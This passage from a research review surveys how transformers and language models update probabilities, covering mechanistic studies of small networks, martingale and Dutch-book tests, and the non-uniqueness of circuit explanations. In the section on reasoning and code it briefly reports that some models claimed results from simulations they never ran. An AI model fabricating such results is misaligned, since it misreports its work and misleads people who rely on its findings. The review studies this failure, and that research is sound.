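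The LSTM's failures are the most informative. It did well at matching, was no better than the feed-forward network at tracking and was at chance on recall. Agarwal and colleagues explain this by what each task requires. Matching requires only a growing record of used outputs. Tracking also requires the network to carry its belief forward through the possible changes of state, and recall requires it to look up an earlier item by its content. The LSTM's internal state fits this account. During tracking, a single direction accounted for 92.3% of the variation in its last layer, which contained almost no linear information about the correct uncertainty (R² = 0.004). Mamba's last layer had an R² of 0.40, and its states formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

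Recurrent networks with gates can follow a changing world, since Foucault and Meyniel's small networks did so almost optimally. This LSTM may have had difficulty because it had to read a description of a new process and apply it, whereas their networks faced the same kind of change throughout training, so the weights could adapt to it. Agarwal and colleagues limit their conclusions about architectures to the training procedure they used. The comparison between Mamba and the transformer on tracking is also fragile, because another transformer of nearly the same size, optimised for this task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, far below both figures in the table.

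The researchers also examined how the transformer eliminates possibilities in the matching task. Attention compares a vector from the current position with vectors from the other available positions to determine how much weight each one gets. In the first layer, these comparisons were spread widely. In later layers, they concentrated on the options that the evidence had not ruled out. The transformer therefore seems to narrow down the possibilities from layer to layer within a single position, in addition to any change between positions. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. This shows that every layer is necessary, but many other mechanisms would also need every layer.

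A further experiment shows that testing a network only at its training length can miss a faulty rule. Agarwal and colleagues trained the optimised transformer on tracking sequences of 20 observations, and its error rose to 0.0125 bits on sequences of 30 and 0.029 bits on sequences of 50. They then trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Both networks were very accurate at 20 observations, but the second network's error jumped from 0.0016 bits at that length to 0.555 bits at 30 and 1.79 bits at 50. The largest possible uncertainty about five symbols is 2.32 bits, so an error of 1.79 bits is an almost complete failure.

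### Predicting errors from the Bayesian reference

If a transformer closely matches the Bayesian reference for its training data, it should also make the reference's mistakes when the data change. Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this idea in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of values that changed independently of each other. Each value had eight possibilities, so there were 64 tokens. The transition probabilities were new for each sequence, but the table linking tokens to pairs stayed the same.

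For one test, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the table without retraining the transformer. The values that the transformer extracted from the tokens were then no longer independent, so a predictor that assumed independence would remain less accurate than one that has the exact process, however much evidence it received. They calculated this permanent loss from the Bayesian reference before measuring the transformer. In one version of the test, they predicted a loss of 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was 2.309 bits, and the reference's loss on the same sequences was 2.299.

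In another test, the transition probabilities changed after 256 tokens. The training sequences had never changed partway through, so the reference kept combining outdated evidence with new, as plain addition does when conditions change. Feder and Urbanke predicted an extra loss of 0.345 bits if both sets of probabilities changed, twice the loss if only one set changed. The measured extra loss was 0.350 bits.

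Nobody had to look inside the transformer to make these predictions of systematic failures, but they depend on it having learned the structure of its training data, which is not guaranteed. When the researchers used a new table for every sequence, two-layer transformers had losses of 0.143 and 0.134 bits per token in two training runs, slightly worse than the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers with more training had losses of about 0.040 bits, close to the full reference's 0.038. A prediction based on the full reference would therefore have been wrong for the two-layer transformers.

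Different beliefs can also produce the same prediction. The coin's estimated chance of heads is 0.5 both after one head and one tail and after ten of each, but the belief is firmer after ten of each. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the whole belief by having the transformer generate many long continuations of the same sequence. The proportion of heads in each completed sequence is one sample from the transformer's belief about the coin, and the less these samples vary, the firmer the belief. Starting from an empty sequence gives the prior.

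For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, the recovered prior and the belief after 32 tosses both closely matched the correct distributions. The method assumes that the order of the tosses doesn't affect the transformer's belief, so it would not suit a leaky rule.

Aswadi and colleagues also used it to confirm an earlier finding about transformers trained on a limited collection of problems. If the collection is small, the transformer's prior covers only those problems. If it is larger, the transformer behaves as though any problem of the same general type could occur, including ones that never arise in training, even though the narrower prior would give better predictions on its training data.

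### From a rule to a failure

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) traced an error in a transformer's beliefs to a particular step of its computation. Their task closely resembles the example of reports about an unknown fact.

The training data come in groups of three tokens, one giving the value of a cause and two giving the values of its effects. Each value is either plus or minus, and each effect independently matches the cause with a fixed probability. The three tokens appear in random order. When both effects come first, the transformer has to predict the cause from two independent pieces of evidence.

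Each of the three "contexts" has its own six tokens. The effects match the cause with probability 0.7 in the first context, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. In the 0.8 context, each effect is a report from the familiar 0.8 source.

Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. Each transformer practised everything in two of the three contexts. In the third, held-out context, it practised predicting the cause from one effect but never from both. Each context was held out for 15 transformers, which differed in their random starting weights and training sequences. To succeed in the held-out context, a transformer had to apply what it had learned about combining reports to tokens for which it had never combined them.

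In the held-out cases, the transformers correctly predicted that the cause would come next, and their probabilities were much better than those of a random baseline. But their error on these cases was about ten times their average error. Their log-odds were correct after one report but too low after two that agreed.

#### Direction first, amount later

To find the reason, Mohammadpour and Franke traced how the network processes the evidence. Each token's vector has a large part that identifies which of the three variables the token describes (the cause or one of the effects) and a smaller part that represents the variable's value. Only one of the two attention layers is useful, and it roughly averages the vectors of the tokens seen so far.

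If a plus counts as +1 and a minus as −1, the average is 1 after one plus, still 1 after two pluses, and 0 after a plus and a minus. The researchers call the direction in the residual stream that holds this average the "belief coordinate". It takes only three values, so it shows which side the evidence favours but not how much evidence there is. If the transformer used only this number, it would give the same answer after two agreeing reports as after one.

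A standard operation called layer normalisation restores the amount at the last step before the output. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides the result by its overall scale, so it magnifies each component more when the vector is shorter.

The large part of the vector that identifies the variables gets shorter after a second report. Measured from their common average, the vectors for the three variables point in different directions and sum to zero, so the average of any two is the third reversed and halved. The belief coordinate stays the same while most of the vector around it shrinks, so normalisation enlarges that coordinate. Mohammadpour and Franke call this the accumulation gain. To match Bayes' rule, the total gain from one report to two agreeing ones must be 2. Normalisation supplies most of it, and other parts of the network supply the rest.

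An analyst who read only the belief coordinate would wrongly predict that the transformer ignores the number of reports. A later step makes up for the missing information, much as the feed-forward network in Mess3 makes up for the errors of simple addition.

#### Why two agreeing reports count for too little

In the held-out context, the vector shrinks too little, with its squared scale dropping only 67% as much as in the other contexts. Normalisation therefore magnifies the belief too little, and two agreeing reports move the log-odds less than they should.

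The 67% refers to the shrinkage, not to the belief. The paper doesn't give the exact gain in the held-out context, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose normalisation did all the magnifying and the squared scale normally fell from 4 to 1. The scale would then fall from 2 to 1, which gives the correct gain of 2. With 67% of that drop, the squared scale would fall only to 1.99 and the scale to 1.41, so the gain would be 1.42. For the 0.8 source, the log-odds after two agreeing reports would be 1.42 × 1.386 = 1.97 instead of 2.773.

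| Reports | Bayesian reference | Illustrative held-out transformer (assumed gain 1.42) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A, A | 0.941 | 0.877 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

This is under-reaction in a clearly defined class of inputs. Counting correct answers would not reveal it, but it would matter to someone who acted only on probabilities above 0.9.

The table also rules out a low weight on every report, because the first answer would have been wrong, and a leak, because the two conflicting reports would not have cancelled out. But a cap on the log-odds at 1.97 would produce the same three answers. No test with at most two reports of equal strength could distinguish the cap from a weak gain, but changing the belief inside the network could.

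#### Changing the belief directly

Mohammadpour and Franke made such a change just after the attention layer that updates the belief. They added multiples of one unit, the effect of one report, to the belief coordinate and measured the output. If the coordinate holds the belief about the cause, two predictions should change together.

The first is the prediction of the cause. When the transformer had seen one effect, each added unit moved the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than the correct amount for one report. When it had seen two effects, the same unit moved the log-odds more, and the ratio between the two shifts was close to the accumulation gain. This was also true in the held-out contexts, where the gain is smaller. The result supports a weak gain rather than a cap, since a cap would have made each further unit count for less.

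The second is the prediction of the effect that has not yet appeared. If b is the probability that the cause is A, the probability that the 0.8 source's next report will be A is

0.8b + 0.2(1 − b)

With b = 0.80, this prediction is 0.68. If the intervention raises b to 0.941, the prediction should rise to 0.765. The transformers followed this relationship across the range of changes the researchers tried, most accurately in the 0.9 context. This is good evidence that the coordinate works as a belief about the cause, because a direction that only pushed the output towards one answer would not be expected to shift the other prediction by the right amount.

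The intervention tested the belief coordinate but did not repair the error. To test the explanation directly, one could restore the missing shrinkage in the held-out context and check whether the log-odds after two agreeing reports rise to the correct value.

#### What the geometry could not resolve

Mohammadpour and Franke found this failure in the transformers' behaviour rather than predicting it from the rule. Their internal analysis then located it in the final normalisation. The geometry alone would have suggested that there was no failure, because the belief coordinate looked the same in held-out and fully trained contexts, and the directions that attention combines were almost equally well aligned in both.

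The researchers then looked for why the vector shrinks too little. The token embeddings, two attention layers and two feed-forward networks all add to the residual stream. The squared scale of the final vector depends on the size of each of these five contributions and on how well each pair lines up, which gives 15 terms. The sizes were nearly the same in held-out and fully trained contexts. The difference came from the alignments, where many small discrepancies added up and no single pair accounted for the deficit. The researchers could not identify the cause from the approximate geometric picture, because it could not resolve differences this small.

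## Measuring how large language models revise stated probabilities

Mohammadpour and Franke could trace an error through their transformers partly because the networks were small. Large language models have billions of parameters, and the companies behind many of the strongest ones do not release the weights. Researchers therefore usually study only a model's answers. They ask for a probability, give the model evidence, ask again, and look for a rule that would produce the change.

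### Asking for the parts of Bayes' rule

The most direct method is to ask the model for every quantity in Bayes' rule. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. It also estimated the percentage of doctors who perform surgery and the percentage of nurses who do. These percentages are the likelihoods, so the researchers could calculate the posterior implied by the model's own numbers.

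Both models came close to that posterior, but the order of the questions mattered. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, which makes the surgeon certain to be the doctor whatever the prior. When Claude gave the likelihoods first, so that the zero was already in the conversation, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 1.00, the only consistent answer. Its median posterior was 0.95 when it gave the likelihoods last.

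The zero also makes the reference posterior sensitive to rounding. Suppose the prior chance that the woman is the doctor is 0.3, and that 40% of doctors and 0.4% of nurses perform surgery. If the woman performed surgery, the correct posterior is 0.977. Rounding 0.4% down to 0% raises the posterior to 1, so an answer of 0.95 appears to be off by 0.05 instead of 0.027.

Researchers can ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability that the model assigns to each letter, instead of asking it for a number. Because models may favour a letter for its position, *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) repeats each question with the answers rotated through all the positions and combines the results.

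The probabilities that language models state need not obey the laws of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. For example, if exactly one of two events must happen and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a bettor using those probabilities should be willing to pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly 1. When the researchers asked three models about related future events in separate conversations, the answers violated the law being tested in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and law. When they asked within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. An analyst who takes the prior from one conversation and the posterior from another may therefore mistake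 inconsistency between conversations for a response to evidence.

### From answers to a rule

With a model's stated probabilities before and after the evidence, the analyst can fit the two weights in Grether's form. A simpler version fits a line relating the change in the model's log-odds to the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The slope measures the size of the updates, while the correlation measures how consistently they follow the evidence. A model that always moves half as far as it should has a slope of 0.5 and a correlation of 1. Random scatter in the updates lowers the correlation but need not change the slope.

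When a question has many possible answers, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a single number for the distance between the reference probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p × log(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer that is still possible under the reference distribution. It doesn't show the direction of an error, however. If the correct probability is 0.941, a model that under-reacts and states 0.877 has nearly the same divergence, about 0.02, as one that over-reacts and states 0.979.

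### The martingale test

Both methods need a reference, but the correct likelihoods may be unknown outside artificial tasks. The martingale test avoids this problem by using the fact that a Bayesian does not expect new evidence to raise or lower their belief on average. If they expected to become more confident, they should already be more confident.

The 0.8 source shows why. After one report of A, the probability of A is 0.80. The next report will be A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which would raise the belief to 0.941. Otherwise the report will be B, which would lower it to 0.5. The average of the two outcomes is

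0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80

so the expected change is zero. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The next table applies other rules to the same correct starting belief of 0.80.

| Rule | Belief after A | Belief after B | Average | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.941 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Evidence counts double | 0.985 | 0.200 | 0.734 | −0.066 |
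| Evidence counts half | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.818 | +0.018 |
| Old belief counts half (the leaky rule) | 0.889 | 0.333 | 0.711 | −0.089 |

From a starting belief of 0.20, the expected changes have the opposite signs. A rule that over-reacts therefore tends to pull high beliefs down and low beliefs up, while a rule that under-reacts tends to push both further from the middle. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by fitting a line to the change in belief against the earlier belief. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, where the model gives too much weight to its earlier belief, and a negative slope indicates over-reaction.

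The table also shows that doubling the evidence and halving the old belief both produce negative slopes, so the sign of the slope alone can't distinguish the two. A model that ignored all evidence would still pass the test, because the test only detects predictable changes in belief and this model's beliefs would never change.

A related test from economics compares how far beliefs move with how much uncertainty they lose. For a Bayesian, the expected squared movement equals the expected drop in uncertainty, where uncertainty is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the 0.8 example, both are 0.085. If the evidence is given double weight, the expected movement is 0.277 but the expected drop is only 0.197. Excess movement is a sign of over-reaction.

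Imprecise measurement can make a rational model fail both tests. If an analyst reads a belief of 0.80 as 0.85, the next reading will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, showed this by reading a simulated Bayesian's beliefs with random errors. The usual calculation gave a slope of −0.035 instead of 0. They corrected it by using the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error does not affect the current update. The slope became 0.002, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

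### Early findings

In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes applied the martingale idea to predictions that language models made from data in their prompts. According to *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026), these predictions often violated both the martingale property and exchangeability, which requires that the order of interchangeable data makes no difference.

In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude 1.2 choose between slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They fitted a value-learning rule to its choices and found a learning rate of 0.86 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for outcomes worse than expected. If a machine's estimated value starts at 25 cents, one win raises it to 46.5 cents, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it back below 25. A model with this rule will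 keep returning to a poor machine that happened to pay early.

Seven other language models of the period also learned asymmetrically. But the asymmetry reversed for machines that the model had not chosen. It disappeared when the prompt described somebody else as making the choices, so a change of wording could change the fitted rule. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in agents they had trained specifically to earn rewards in such tasks, and suggest that the asymmetry may be a reasonable strategy there. The fitted quantities are estimates of payoffs, so the learning rates don't directly measure departures from Bayes' rule.

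### Beliefs in words, activations and actions

The estimates a model states, those an analyst can decode from its activations, and those its actions imply may all differ. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compared all three in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent that follows a fixed, hidden strategy. The researchers asked the model about hidden facts such as the opponent's strategy. They also trained linear maps to predict the same facts from its activations, much as Shai and colleagues did with small transformers.

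The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. Because the researchers trained the maps on the true answers, a decoded belief is the best linear estimate of the truth, whether or not the model relies on it. To check whether the maps themselves could be making the inference, the researchers trained similar maps directly on the record of the game. These maps did almost as well at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is close to a count of past moves. They stayed near chance on harder quantities, such as which of two types of opponent the model faced, so for those quantities the inference came from the model.

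The models also made poor use of this information. Choosing the best reply to the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of the games. Llama's choices covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play. Shifting the activations towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy moved the model's play closer to the matching strategy in around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%, so the decoded belief does affect the choice, but weakly.

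Akke and colleagues found much closer agreement between what models said and what they did when choosing chemical and biological experiments. They had another model, GPT-5-mini, read each model's written reasoning and estimate how likely that model thought each option was to be part of the best experiment. These estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with beliefs calculated from how often each option appeared in the experiments the model then proposed. Written reasoning may explain the difference between the two studies, because Akke and colleagues took the stated beliefs from the text leading up to each choice, whereas the models in the repeated games had to reply with a single letter.

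### Updates that become too small

Sobotka and colleagues also measured belief updating in 800 repeated games against one of two possible types of opponent. The types chose A and B with different probabilities, so each move provided a known amount of evidence. At first, Llama's decoded belief moved by about the right amount, with a slope near 1. In later rounds it under-reacted, with a slope below 1. The correlation between the decoded and Bayesian updates also fell, to less than half its initial value by round 10. In a poker game and a game of hidden identities, it fell that far by turn 3. Llama's stated beliefs followed the Bayesian updates less closely from the start, and even less closely later.

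The falling slope suggests that the model gives new evidence less and less weight, but forgetting old evidence could produce the same pattern. The leaky rule L' = 0.5L + evidence, where L is the log-odds, halves the old log-odds at each step but always counts the new report in full. When this rule is applied to the 0.8 source in many runs, half with A true and half with B true, the slope of its updates against the Bayesian ones is 1 at the first report, 0.82 at the second and 0.73 at the third, and eventually approaches 0.64. The slope falls because the old belief usually favours the same answer as the new report, so losing half of that belief offsets some of what the report adds. Including the old log-odds in the regression would separate the two explanations.

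A simple leak doesn't fit all the game results either. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to decode from Llama's activations, and the middle ones were the hardest. Under a leak, the first move should have faded most. But ease of decoding is only indirect evidence of how much weight a move receives.

### Over-reaction in laboratory problems

Akke and colleagues studied a task in which models have both prior knowledge and new data. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 searched for the best experiments in seven collections of published results. One collection contained 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a small batch of experiments and then saw their results.

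The researchers varied how much chemistry the prompt revealed to test whether prior knowledge caused entrenchment. One version named the substances, another replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept the chemical properties, and a third disguised the task as a choice among unrelated words such as types of car and tree. If it did, entrenchment should have appeared mainly when the prompt named the substances.

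The models over-reacted with every version of the prompt. Even after the correction for measurement error, the martingale slope was negative and beliefs moved too much at every step. The first batch of results changed beliefs the most, about three times as much as a typical later batch.

The judge, GPT-5-mini, inferred these beliefs from the models' reasoning, and the correction assumes that the judge's errors average out and are unrelated from one step to the next. A judge that consistently exaggerated the models' confidence could still distort the result. The beliefs calculated from the proposed experiments are some evidence against this, because they agreed well with the judge's estimates and do not depend on how emphatically a model writes.

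Over-reaction also affected the search. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but the candidates they chose were unusually similar to ones already listed in the prompt. When the researchers removed the list and let two of the models learn from the results only through a statistical tool, those models' choices more closely matched their stated intention to explore. Telling the models to consider every candidate had not changed how much they explored. The raw results in the prompt therefore seem to have been part of the cause of the narrow search.

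### Reasoning and code

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Filbry and colleagues tested how much this reasoning improves belief updating by running the same models on two tasks with it turned on and off.

ProteinWorld is a set of invented scientific problems with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the model a prior, all the relevant probability distributions and the results so far, and the model must state a probability for each class. A formula gives the exact answer in the simple version, but no such formula exists for the hard version, so its reference answer comes from a computer simulation.

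The other task is Twenty Questions, in which the model must identify an animal. Nobody can write down the correct likelihood of every answer for every animal, so Filbry and colleagues built the reference from the model's own judgements. This part of the study therefore tests whether the model combines its judgements consistently, not whether they are right.

Without reasoning, all five models soon diverged widely from the reference in both tasks. By the end, they gave the correct answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian agent choosing its own experiments did. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did no better than guessing.

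With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posterior in the simple version, regardless of how many results they had seen. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, reasoning reduced errors substantially, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

In the hard version, models using reasoning alone set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation, but then either reported results from simulations they had never run or used approximations that were too crude. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the reference closely.

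### Reports that share a source

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on evidence that is not independent. In each problem, two sources each pass on three reports about an unknown fact. Every report is correct with probability 0.65, but errors at a source can make its three reports wrong together. They varied the correlation between reports from the same source and told the models the parameters, so the correct posterior was known.

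Suppose that both answers start out equally likely and that one source's three reports all agree. The correct belief then depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between the reports | Value in independent reports | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 0.865 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.741 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.688 |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.000 | 0.650 |

Developers often tell a model to count each source only once, which is correct for copied reports but discards useful evidence when the reports are independent. Shao and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without this instruction. On independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave answers within 0.001 of the value the instruction implies in all 744 problems, and their mean squared error rose by 0.044. Following the instruction perfectly gives an error of 0.044, so the two models must have been almost exactly right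 without it.

Smaller models did worse. With exact copies, the instruction reduced Claude Haiku 5.5's mean squared error by 0.030, so its root-mean-square error without the instruction must have been at least 17 percentage points. Double counting is the likely cause, although the size of the error doesn't establish its direction. With independent reports, the instruction made Haiku's answers worse. GPT-6 Luna's answers matched the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems with independent reports, but they still improved because they had been further from the truth without it.

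### Why the findings conflict

The studies describe models that under-react, over-react, cling to their priors or follow Bayes' rule almost exactly.

| Study | Models | Source of the beliefs | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samanta and colleagues | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 70 billion parameters | Probabilities of answer options | On coin flips, small models often under-react and large ones often over-react |
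| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, gpt-oss | Activations and statements | Updates become too small as the game goes on |
| Akke and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three others | Written reasoning and proposed experiments | Over-reaction |
| Filbry and colleagues | Phi-4 and versions of Qwen, Gemma and Gemini | Stated probabilities | Large errors without reasoning, near-exact answers with it when a formula exists |
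| Shao and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Stated probabilities | Near-exact answers from the two larger models on independent reports |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of reasoning, because Filbry and colleagues varied the reasoning while keeping the model and task the same. A lack of reasoning could also explain why models did poorly in the repeated games, where they had to answer immediately. But the models in the laboratory problems reasoned at length and still over-reacted.

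The difference between those problems and ProteinWorld is probably whether the model is given the likelihoods. ProteinWorld supplies all of them, so a model that can write down Bayes' rule only has to calculate. A chemist's table of yields includes none, so the model has to judge how much one good result reveals about a solvent. Reasoning can correct mistakes in the calculation and still leave mistakes in that judgement.

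Whether new evidence arrives also matters. Akke and colleagues cite *Martingale Score* as evidence that models become entrenched when they reason repeatedly about matters such as future events or academic papers. They attribute the difference from their own results to the fact that those models received no new data. Imprecise measurement is unlikely to explain the entrenchment, because it pushes the slope in the negative direction.

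The way researchers ask for a belief can also have a large effect. Samanta and colleagues showed models 100 flips of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next one. If 75 flips were heads and every bias was equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is 76/102, or 0.745. Large models often gave probabilities much closer to 0 or 1 than the correct probability. Some of this apparent over-reaction could come from models choosing the more likely outcome, because a model that simply gives its best answer would put nearly all its probability on "heads" whenever heads is more likely. Small models gave visibly different answers when the same flips arrived one per message instead of all at once.

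The effect of model generation is harder to isolate because the newest models, which produced some of the best results, also received problems with fully specified probabilities. Nobody has run all these tests on the same set of old and new models. Size has a clearer effect. In the coin task, larger models distinguished more sharply between coins with different biases, even when the probabilities they gave were too extreme.

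Some of the conflict may also come from how the updates are measured. The leaky rule's updates look too small when compared with Bayesian updates in later rounds, as in the repeated games. Under the martingale test, the same rule appears to over-react, because it moves a belief of 0.80 to 0.711 on average. The two results could in principle reflect a single rule that forgets old evidence. Testing this would require taking both measurements on the same model and task.

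### Training a model on Bayesian answers

Developers might try to correct a faulty rule by training the model on better answers. Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of training in a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. The user has fixed preferences about features such as price and duration, which the model has to infer. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the user's true choices and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong.

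*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on users' true choices. The original model's agreement was near the chance level of one in three. Training on Bayesian recommendations may have worked better because a model can work them out from the available evidence, while nobody could reliably infer the user's true choice in the early rounds.

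The Bayes-trained model's mistakes were also more Bayesian than the other copy's. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last choice. The other copy's averages were 48% and 26%. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either copy's accuracy.

The Bayes-trained model could still have become better at choosing flights without forming better beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained linear maps to decode each model's belief about the user. After four rounds, the KL divergence of the decoded beliefs from the Bayesian belief was 0.25 for the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 for the other copy. They then fed the decoded beliefs into the correct decision formula. The Bayes-trained model chose about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed, while the other copy's beliefs contained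 information that it did not use in its recommendations. Transferring the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the other copy improved its choices, but not to the same level.

Bayesian training therefore changed both the model's beliefs and how it used them, at least in this task. The evidence that the model calculates in a Bayesian way internally is weaker. Interventions that inserted a chosen prior had only a partial effect, and no single layer or token accounted for that effect. More accurate decoded beliefs also didn't predict choices closer to the assistant's.

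Training can also teach a model to follow update rules that depart from Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues gave models equations for several update rules, including Grether's, and asked them to use the equations to judge criminal trials. Large models could approximately follow the equations from the prompt alone, but small models struggled. Reinforcement learning that rewarded small models for beliefs matching the equation reduced their error by 26.5% on settings of the equations not used in training. The rule an analyst measures in a large model may therefore depend partly on the model's instructions.

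Developers can also move the updating out of the model. For systems that coordinate several models and tools, Papamarkou and colleagues recommend a separate program that keeps the probabilities, treats each model's output as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. The program would still need estimates of how reliable and how independent those outputs are. Filbry and colleagues question whether such strict external control is still necessary, because reasoning models that did their own updating performed about as well as systems that fix much of the calculation externally. They would still keep an explicit record of the beliefs, so that the beliefs stay consistent between conversations and people can inspect them.

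## When an extracted rule misleads

An analyst who tested language models only in repeated games, or only on laboratory problems, might infer the wrong update rule and then predict the wrong failures. Researchers have documented several other ways a rule can fit a network and still mislead.

### Several explanations can fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough for a computer to try a very large number of candidate explanations. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

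There are several ways to compute XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. Both algorithms give the same answers for all four input pairs, so an explanation has to specify which algorithm the network uses and which units carry out each step.

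Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. They first looked for circuits, parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits, and could interpret each one as a working arrangement of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that matched the intermediate steps. To test a match, they used interchange interventions, which replace the activity of some units with their activity on a different input. If the match is right, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

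The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the benefit levelled off at four functions.

These are toy networks, but larger ones provide similar evidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

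Two explanations predict the same errors if they differ only in which units they say carry out the update rule. If they propose different rules, they may predict different errors on other tasks even when they give identical answers on one, as the cap and the weak gain would have in the common-cause task.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) found that many differences between circuits are harmless. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The circuits varied with how common the tokens were, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. But connections that appeared only in circuits for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core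 shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task that required two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference between the rules.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable choices of analysis can produce different circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. An analyst therefore has to test whether two circuits do the same job.

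### What narrows the choice

Limiting the form explanations can take is one way to reduce their number. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an analyst can match any network to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, but this assumes something about how networks store information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a meaningful comparison requires a fixed level of detail.

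Another way is to collect more informative data. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs had exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay after the input. Recording only the input and that output could not distinguish the two networks, however many trials were run. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

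He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. Let D be the average information per trial that separates the actual mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the analyst accepts an error probability of α, the average number of trials must be at least

log(1/α) / D

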